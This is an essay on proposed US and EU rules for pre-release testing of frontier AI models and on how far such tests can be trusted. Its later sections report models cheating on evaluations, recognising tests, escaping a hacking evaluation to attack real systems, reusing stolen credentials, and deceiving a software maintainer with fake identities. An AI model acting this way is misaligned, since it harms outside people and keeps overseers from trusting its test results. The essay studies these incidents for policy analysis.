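Suppose Kestrel's developer gives the NSA access on 1 April. On 20 April the reviewers find the danger to the power grid and recommend that the company add a filter that blocks such attacks and show that it works. The company then has to build the filter before it can sell Kestrel. If the reviewers need more time, they can take until the end of May. If they have not finished by then, Kestrel can go on sale with the danger in place.

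The bill takes its choice of agency, the NSA, and its 30-day deadline from Trump's order. The time limit protects companies from indefinite delay, but an overworked NSA could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline, most likely in a month when several companies finish models. The bill's effect would depend heavily on what the agency may recommend. If the NSA advised adding a filter, the company could still decide whether to release the model, but advice not to release it at all would amount to refusing a licence. MeriTalk mentions neither an appeal nor a penalty.

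Lawler's public case for regulating these models comes from his comments on a separate bill, which would make developers publish information about their training data and tests. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* quotes him as saying that bill was about getting ahead of AI "before it outpaces common-sense guardrails". The same reason applies to a security review, although that is a different remedy from disclosure.

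### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025, more than six months before Mythos appeared. The bill would make testing mandatory, and its stated purpose is to ensure that "regulatory decisions are made on the basis of empirical testing".

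The bill would apply to any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and supply, on request, a system's code, training data, weights and design details. Testers would try to break a system's safeguards at least as skilfully as real attackers, and would look for signs of "scheming", which the bill defines as deceiving the people who design or operate a system. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks.

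A developer that does not take part may not deploy its system, including by publishing the weights. Violations carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. But the bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so if testers find that a model can help to build a nerve agent, a developer that has cooperated fully may still release it the next day. The bill therefore addresses the objection that careless companies can avoid tests, but it does not give officials the power to act on the results.

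Hawley and Blumenthal left that decision for later. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to use the test results to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, which could include licensing rules. The secretary would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The programme would also develop options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The senators regard this attention to extreme scenarios as a strength, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

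The bill's drafting has weaknesses that would matter to a developer. It sets no deadline for a test and does not define "participate". If the word means handing over the model and answering questions, a company can comply in a week. If it means finishing every test, the department could delay a release for months without deciding against it. The list of things to test for is also very broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would cover ordinary mistakes. Testers must also estimate the risk of a "significant erosion" of healthy labour markets, which no laboratory test of a single model could measure.

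Still, other legislators have taken up the idea. A draft from the office of Sen. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, includes a title on AI risk with the same section headings as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. An earlier Senate bill, from the 2023–24 Congress, would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models.

### Cantwell's framework and its neighbours

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published an outline on 7 October 2026 and called for "clear safety standards, continuous testing, and reporting of serious failures", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Under her proposal, NIST would write standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, including through cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and agents that escape from secure test environments. Government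 and independent experts would test those systems continuously. Before a developer released a covered model, independent auditors would check that it met the federal safeguards.

Continuous testing is useful because a model's dangers can change after release, when users find new tricks or the developer connects it to new tools. Cantwell's proposal goes further here than Gottheimer's, which restarts reviews only after a substantial modification. But her text is an outline rather than a bill, and it sets no time limit or penalty.

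It could also change the role of NIST, which usually writes voluntary guidance. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, from the free-market Cato Institute, listed her reliance on NIST among the framework's good points for that reason. But if a model must pass an audit against NIST's standards before release, those standards are no longer voluntary for its developer. Companies that now help NIST write flexible guidance might start to argue over every word.

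Other proposals would use different kinds of pressure:

- Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that wants enforceable federal rules, asked the administration in May to make companies pass a security review before they could receive government contracts. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reports that CAISI would lead the work on requirements, and that Congress would create an enforcement office in the Commerce Department. The rules would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI.
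- The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. This resembles the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, and it does not require a test of every model.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would make developers keep the ability to shut their systems down. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).
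- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. For them a test before release comes too late, because the dangerous step is building the system.

### What OpenAI and its rivals asked for

In September 2026 OpenAI joined the calls for mandatory national rules, though it asked for something narrower than a licensing system. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic said the most advanced American models need regulation and independent testing before release. OpenAI's representatives also argued that if the government will not regulate, companies need independent auditors to check their progress. The company's blueprint for a federal framework also relies on evaluations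 for severe risks and on third-party audits.

OpenAI's statements in September support required independent testing in principle, but they do not show that the company would accept the NSA's recommendations as a condition of release. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would satisfy OpenAI's request as the Associated Press reports it, since the Energy Department is independent of the company. A law under which private firms do the testing and the government never sees the model might also satisfy it. A law could also require testing without making a model's release depend on the results.

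Two of OpenAI's rivals have made more specific proposals about release. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the testing had proved reliable, models would be "required to pass it to be deployed in the US market", as quoted in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signalled his support. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. Both plans would give test results more force than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would.

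Trump was unimpressed and asked on 14 September when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Associated Press said both companies may have called for regulation because they were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to influence the rules that would govern them. A company with that motive would ask for mandatory testing in general and then bargain hard over the details, so its position on a particular bill is better evidence of what it wants than its speeches are.

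### The European comparison

The European Union already has binding rules for the most capable models, although it does not require approval before release. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also run its own tests on the model, reduce the serious risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

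Those duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. It can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million.

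American companies that offer their models in Europe have to follow these rules, so an American mandate would not be the first to subject them to required testing. The European rules are also a middle course between CAISI's voluntary testing and drug-style approval, because a developer can release a model without waiting but cannot refuse a later evaluation. This works better for a model that runs on the developer's own servers than for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The Commission has also had enforcement powers for only a few months, which is too short a time to judge whether it will use the strongest of them.

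| | American AI Security Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Cantwell framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | NSA | Energy Department | Government and independent experts; auditors check compliance | Developer; the Commission may also test |
| What triggers a test | Release or substantial modification of a model covered by Commerce rules | Training above 10^26 operations | Potential for catastrophic harm, under NIST standards | Presumed systemic risk above 10^25 operations; the Commission tests if it has doubts |
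| Time limit | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | None | None given | No waiting period before release |
| Effect on release | Generally depends on following NSA's recommendations; allowed if the government misses its deadline | Barred without participation, whatever the result | Audit must come first | No approval needed; the Commission can later seek restriction or recall |
| Penalty | None reported | At least $1 million a day | None given | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

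### Drugs, aircraft and cars

Supporters of required testing often point out that Americans accept government checks on other dangerous products. The comparison is fair in principle, but its usefulness in designing a law depends on what each regulator measures.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular illness at a particular dose. The manufacturer gives the drug to some patients and a placebo or another treatment to others, and agency staff examine the results. A general-purpose model has no single use or dose, and the harm it does depends on who is using it. The closest equivalent is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and others attempt it without. Such a study measures only one danger at a time and does not measure benefits, which the FDA has to weigh. The reviews in the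 American AI Security Act cover only dangers, so they would not give the NSA evidence of benefits to weigh against them.

Drug law offers a lesson about deadlines. From 1938 to 1962, an American company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected, much as Gottheimer's bill would allow a model's release when the review time runs out. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, doubted the safety of a sedative called thalidomide. She kept asking the manufacturer for more data, and each request restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, and Congress responded in 1962 by requiring the FDA's explicit approval before a new drug could be sold. Under Gottheimer's bill, an NSA reviewer with similar doubts could extend the review only once, by 30 days.

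The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose aircraft certification Amodei took as his model, approves each new design against detailed engineering standards for its structure, engines and controls. On large passenger aircraft, a failure that would cause a catastrophe must be extremely unlikely, and engineers aim for a probability of about one in a billion per hour of flight. They can calculate such figures because they know how often parts fail and how one failure leads to another. Nobody can yet calculate the probability that an AI agent will break out of its test environment during an hour of work. A developer may also change its model many times in the time it takes to certify one aircraft design.

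The FAA's experience also shows how certification can go wrong. The agency lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking because they know the designs best. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down, and 346 people died. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled FAA officials about that software. A law requiring AI testing could fail in the same way if testers depended on the developer for information, which is an argument for the wide access to code and weights in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

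Car makers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal standards and do not need approval to sell it. One standard limits how far a crash dummy's chest may compress in a frontal collision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration then buys cars, tests some of them and can order a recall. The published crash ratings that AP contrasted with CAISI's work are separate from those standards, and a car with a poor rating can still go on sale. Self-certification would suit a fast-moving industry, and the European rules for AI come closest to it. But it requires standards precise enough for companies to know whether they comply. AI has no equivalent of the chest limit, because nobody has agreed what score on a hacking test makes a model too dangerous to sell.

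Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks regulators should adjust their expectations because AI differs from mature industries. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he argued that a mature understanding of AI's risks could easily take decades to develop. He recommended that companies adopt rough safety practices early and keep revising them, and that governments encourage this instead of imposing detailed rules or waiting. His article is an argument against writing a permanent pass mark into law now. It is more compatible with required testing if the law fixes only the duty to be tested and lets the tests change, which is roughly what Hawley and Blumenthal propose with their yearly updates and seven-year limit.

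### What a president can require without Congress

Hassett's idea of drug-style approval would almost certainly have needed a new law. A president can bind a private company only by using a power granted by the Constitution or a statute. In 1952 President Harry Truman ordered the takeover of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him because no law allowed it. In recent years the Court has required clear wording from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance, and no statute clearly provides for an agency to license AI models.

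Biden relied on a narrower authority, the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets presidents direct industry for national defence, for example by requiring companies to fill government orders first. It also lets the government collect information about the industries that defence relies on. Biden's order used that power to require companies to report their training plans and how they protected their models' weights, as well as their red-team results. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation to require the reports quarterly, but it had not finalised it when Trump revoked the order.

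Critics said Biden was stretching a law about industrial production to supervise software. No court had settled the question before the order ended. Even on the broadest reading, the power Biden used only covers collecting information, so a president who revived his method could demand test results but could not use it to block the release of a model that did badly.

Presidents do have stronger powers over particular companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Such a letter requires one company to get permission for exports that others may make freely. It was probably the legal basis for the suspension of access described earlier, which TechCentral calls the "Fable 5 shutdown".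 Export law covers what leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals, so it is a poor basis for a general duty to test. But a letter can restrict a company severely, with much less warning than a published statute would give.

A president also has more freedom over what the government buys. The contract rule that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed could begin with an executive order, but a developer that did not want federal customers could ignore the rule. Supporters need Congress, which can regulate products sold across state lines, to impose a duty on every developer.

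### Free speech and trade secrets

A statute would still face constitutional challenges. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, a rule that stops someone from publishing until an official agrees. A developer could argue that a model's code and weights are a form of speech, and that requiring an NSA review before they are published is censorship. That argument would have some support from a 1999 ruling, in which a federal appeals panel found that export licensing for encryption code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did.

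Defenders of a mandate reply that the government would be regulating what a model does, regardless of the ideas it expresses. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the ban was aimed at the program's function. That reasoning fits a test of a model's hacking ability fairly well, but it would fit badly if officials also tested the model's political opinions. The free-speech objection is probably strongest for a researcher who wants to publish open weights, and weaker for a company that sells access to a model on its own servers.

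A bill's procedures could also affect whether it survives in court. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, then either grant a licence or go to court and prove its case. If judges applied similar rules to AI models, the deadline in Gottheimer's bill would help it survive. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which has no deadline and no provision for court review, would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

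Companies also worry about protecting their secrets, because a model's weights may be worth billions of dollars and each extra copy gives thieves another target. The Supreme Court dealt with a comparable complaint in 1984, when the chemical company Monsanto objected to the government's use of test data it had submitted for pesticide approval. The Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising not to. But a company that submits data knowing how the law allows officials to use it has little ground to object. Congress could therefore require access to a model as long as it set out the conditions in advance.

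That legal protection for a mandate does not stop spies from stealing the weights. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill lets the energy secretary ask for weights but sets no rules for how the department must guard them. A mandate could copy the protections against theft in Trump's June order and also let officials test the most valuable models on the developer's premises.

### Public opinion

Polls from the 2026 election season show concern about AI but don't measure support for required testing. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so many of the 56% may have been thinking about electricity and land. CBS News reported that nearly two-thirds of Americans in its own poll believed government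 policy would probably not make sure people use AI in appropriate ways. Those respondents might want a stricter law or might doubt that officials could administer one. Neither account gives the sample size or the full question.

Polls would be more useful if they reflected the choice Congress faces. Pollsters could ask whether the government should test powerful models before release even if this delayed them, and whether officials should be able to stop a release. Respondents might well support testing but divide over the power to stop a release.

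The immediate obstacle to required testing is in Washington. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation could not be rushed. Bills passed by the incoming Democratic Congress would still face a veto from Trump, who has called warnings about AI taking over the world a "hoax". Some states are acting without Congress, including Florida, which is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. That would restrict the company earlier than any pre-release test.

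## Whether tests can support a release decision

Gottheimer's bill and the administration's voluntary scheme both rely on officials to judge a model within weeks. Both depend on the assumption that a model's behaviour in tests is a guide to how it will behave when millions of people use it. This assumption is much safer when testers find a danger than when they find none.

### A few successes can prove a capability

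To show that a model can do something, testers only have to see it succeed. In April 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The model took over the whole network in three, which no earlier model had managed. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

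Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But three successes are enough to show that the model can take over a network like this one, and an attacker who fails can try again.

The simulation had no active defenders, so UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. It therefore built harder targets. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI spent five months on one called Zero Energy, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it.

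Results that UK AISI published on 1 December showed that the prediction was wrong. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 attempts that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

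Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many caveats to these results. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards. Automated protection was running, but no security team was watching. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than the testers had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

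Most of those conditions made the test easier than a real attack, so the success rate probably overstates what the models would achieve against a company with good defenders. But many companies do not have good defenders, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's view that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

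### Why a failure proves less

A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill or because the testers did not draw it out. Getting a model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation, includes giving the model suitable tools, clear instructions and enough computing time.

In April Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. UK AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that led there. Its performance on the simulations was still improving when it reached the budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). By May UK AISI had tested a model that completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An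 official who had treated the April failure as evidence of a lasting limit would have been wrong within weeks.

Budgets matter beyond that case. UK AISI reported in the summer that raising the cap on computing changes how capable agents appear and how fast the field seems to be advancing. CAISI's limit of 300 messages per run on ExploitBench is a similar cap. Caps are unavoidable because every test has to end, but an attacker with more money than the tester can exceed them.

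The choice of target can mislead in the same way. In September the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains on the easy, medium and hard challenges but no successes in the top "Elite" class. Yet the same model repeatedly broke into Zero Energy. The results do not conflict, since the targets were different, but someone who read only Irregular's report could have concluded that the model still could not break into hardened systems.

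### Three answers for one model

Testers also run short of tasks that are long enough. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon". It collects software tasks, records how long skilled people need for each, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. As models improve, they complete nearly all of these tasks, so the result comes to depend on a few very long ones.

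In June 2026 METR (2026) applied the method to GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test or breaking the task's rules. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR could treat the cheating attempts in three ways, and each produced a different time horizon.

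| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based that judgment on OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend.

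Suppose a law required a special review for any model with a time horizon above 48 hours. Sol would not need the review under METR's standard method but would need it under either alternative, even though its behaviour would be the same. People can reasonably disagree about how to score cheating. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task as set, but its ability to find an unexpected way to its goal may make it more dangerous.

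In July, UK AISI reported that all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it had examined tried to cheat on its hacking tests. The rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results and says that, to its knowledge, no cheating has inflated them, but this review can catch only cheating that the reviewers would recognise.

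### Models that recognise tests

Another weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and it often has good clues that it is being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's research activity.

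METR saw Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as one limitation of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a wider "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in pre-release tests and in use. It warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as models get better at telling tests from real use.

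Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but it is harder to measure how much detecting a test changes the model's behavior. They would have to compare its behavior in the test with its behavior in real use, which is what the test was meant to predict. A model that detects a test might behave better because its output will be checked, or worse because nobody can get hurt.

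METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI caught the misbehaviour and told METR about it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning could make every possible result a cause for alarm. To address this, METR wants better access, including evidence that developers are not training models to hide their intentions. It says a traditional test before release cannot supply that evidence.

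### What a thousand clean runs are worth

Even if a model never recognised a test, rare failures would be hard to exclude. Suppose testers give Kestrel, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, a series of tasks and it misbehaves in none of them. Call the true chance of misbehaviour in one task *p*. If the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record, the testers set that chance at 5%:

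(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on Kestrel's failure rate is therefore 0.3%. If customers then use Kestrel ten million times, a failure rate at that bound would produce about 30,000 failures. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the testers cannot determine it from 1,000 runs.

The bound falls slowly as testers add clean runs. Lowering it to one failure in a million would take three million of them, which would cost about $500 million at $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. Testers can run millions of short, cheap tasks, but not millions of the long ones in which an agent has the most opportunity to cause trouble.

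OpenAI has published data on how often a rare failure occurs. It ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of 54,218 internal tasks for Codex, its programming agent, and recorded 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In one case Astra extracted a credential and used it to read Slack messages. Astra's rate was about one flag in 1,600 tasks, so a tester who had tried only 1,000 of those tasks would have had a better than even chance of seeing no serious flag. At the same rate, ten million tasks would produce around 6,300 such flags.

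That projection and the 3/n rule both work only if the tasks resemble real use. A different test of the same two models reversed OpenAI's ranking. In September, UK AISI reported on simulations in which a model working on a security test could also reach software outside the test's scope. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack on that software in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In a supply chain attack, an attacker corrupts software that other people will later install.

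Both findings can be correct because OpenAI used ordinary programming work, while UK AISI set a difficult hacking task and switched off the filters that normally block attacks. UK AISI's instructions also affected the results. After the testers stated that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra completed attacks on outside targets only occasionally. It often asked for permission first, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. Help Net Security reports that UK AISI named Astra's awareness of the simulation as the main limit on the test results.

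A single failure rate for a model, which a regulator might want to write into a rule, means little without a description of the task, the instructions and the safeguards. A test can also find no failures for several reasons. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants and found no confirmed case. But two of the models often refused to do some of the work, and a refused task gives testers little evidence about sabotage.

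### An eight-week trial in a laboratory

Biology is harder to test than hacking because much of the work happens at a laboratory bench. The best public evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off.

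Participants in both groups worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with a success rate of 68.8% compared with 55.3%, but that difference could be due to chance.

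This is good evidence against judging danger from written tests alone. Leading models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, yet they gave most beginners little help in the laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale AI built with CAISI, also consists of written questions, so a high score on it would leave the same doubt about how much a model helps beginners in practice.

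The trial is much weaker evidence that the models were safe. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers later combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered the beginners slightly or more than doubled their success.

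Elicitation was a problem in this trial too, because 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. The researchers also warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case. They tested mid-2025 models with beginners, and a trained biologist might recognise a model's mistakes and get more from it. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial of 2026 models.

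A trial like this is hard to fit within a legal deadline. The laboratory work took 58 days, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February. NSA reviewers with at most 60 days could not recruit the participants, run such a trial and analyse the results. They would have to rely on quicker tests or on trials of earlier models.

### After the test

A test measures one version of a model at one time, and later training can change the result. In October UK AISI reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data for open-weight protein models had worked, but that the effect might not survive further training. Safeguards can also fail without any change to the model. A safeguard that passed every test in January might have failed in March, because in February the institute had announced an automated technique that defeated the best-defended systems.

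A developer may also improve its safeguards after a test. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy result by saying that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protection. By then GPT-6.2 Astra had been on the market for two weeks. OpenAI's point is fair, but a regulator would need to test the released version as well to learn whether the protection works.

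### Tests that reached real systems

Testers turn off safeguards, give the model powerful tools and allow it plenty of time so that a negative result will be believable. These choices made some tests dangerous in the summer of 2026.

The OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face's systems in July had broken out of one of the company's own hacking evaluations. In August, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. Axios reported that Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack after guardrails hindered its attempts to do so with American frontier models. A safeguard test that counts every refusal as a success would count refusals like these, even though they hindered the victim.

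Anthropic found four incidents of its own, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and its actions affected real organisations. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million test transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious. The incidents show that a developer cannot dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought nothing was real, since the model may be wrong.

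The best-documented incident occurred in the British government's own testing. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents working on a hacking exercise acted against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs it found 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem.

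UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not escaped from anything. It had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. The institute accepts part of this criticism. It says it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved, and that faulty instructions led the agents in some runs to treat the task as having no permitted solution.

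But the set-up does not fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs an agent went beyond the task even though it had what it needed to solve it as intended. According to OpenAI, the instructions also identified the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. The incident is good evidence that such behaviour is possible, but poor evidence of how often it would happen elsewhere, because most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent.

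The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. The 3/n rule assumes independent runs, so testers cannot use it if they let agents leave traces for one another.

UK AISI has since introduced live monitoring and tighter network controls, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet off, as Mathur notes. Turning off the internet protects outsiders but makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker would have access to it. More government testing, voluntary or required, means accepting this trade-off and funding the containment. A law that orders tests of the most capable models with their safeguards removed will create new hazards unless it also specifies how testers must isolate the models.

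### Harm before a release date exists

A test at the point of release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, because one of the models responsible was still unreleased. Suppose Kestrel's developer starts testing it in February and gives it to the NSA for review on 1 April. If Kestrel's agents break into a hospital's network in late February, the review cannot prevent the damage.

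UK AISI reached a similar view after its own incident. It now warns of harm from capable agents that exceed their instructions during internal research, as well as from people who misuse public models. OpenAI likewise says that a model with Astra's hacking skill needs safeguards during development and before deployment.

This weakens the case for a rule that applies only once a developer is ready to sell a model. It is less of a problem for rules that apply to models inside the company, such as the FRONTIER Act's summaries of risks from internal use and its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The Accord's voluntary controls also apply during training.

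### What officials may conclude from a result

The usual defence of testing is that an imperfect test can still catch a large danger. Two findings about hacking support this, and neither required measuring a failure rate of one in a million. UK AISI needed only about a dozen runs of each model to find that the two Astra models could break into Zero Energy and Sol could not. OpenAI placed Astra at its highest level of cyber risk because the model gained complete control of a hardened operating system in the company's own tests.

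The defence works best for dangers that are severe and easy to trigger on a computer, and is weaker for rare misbehaviour and biological dangers. Even for hacking, the UK government warns that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use.

This is good news for the main purpose of the administration's scheme. A warning can be useful without being certain, because a bank that repairs a flaw is safer even if the model would never have found it. But if testing on the classified benchmark finds no cyber danger, officials learn only that one set of testers found none in a limited time, and they cannot fairly cite that as proof that the country needs no rules.

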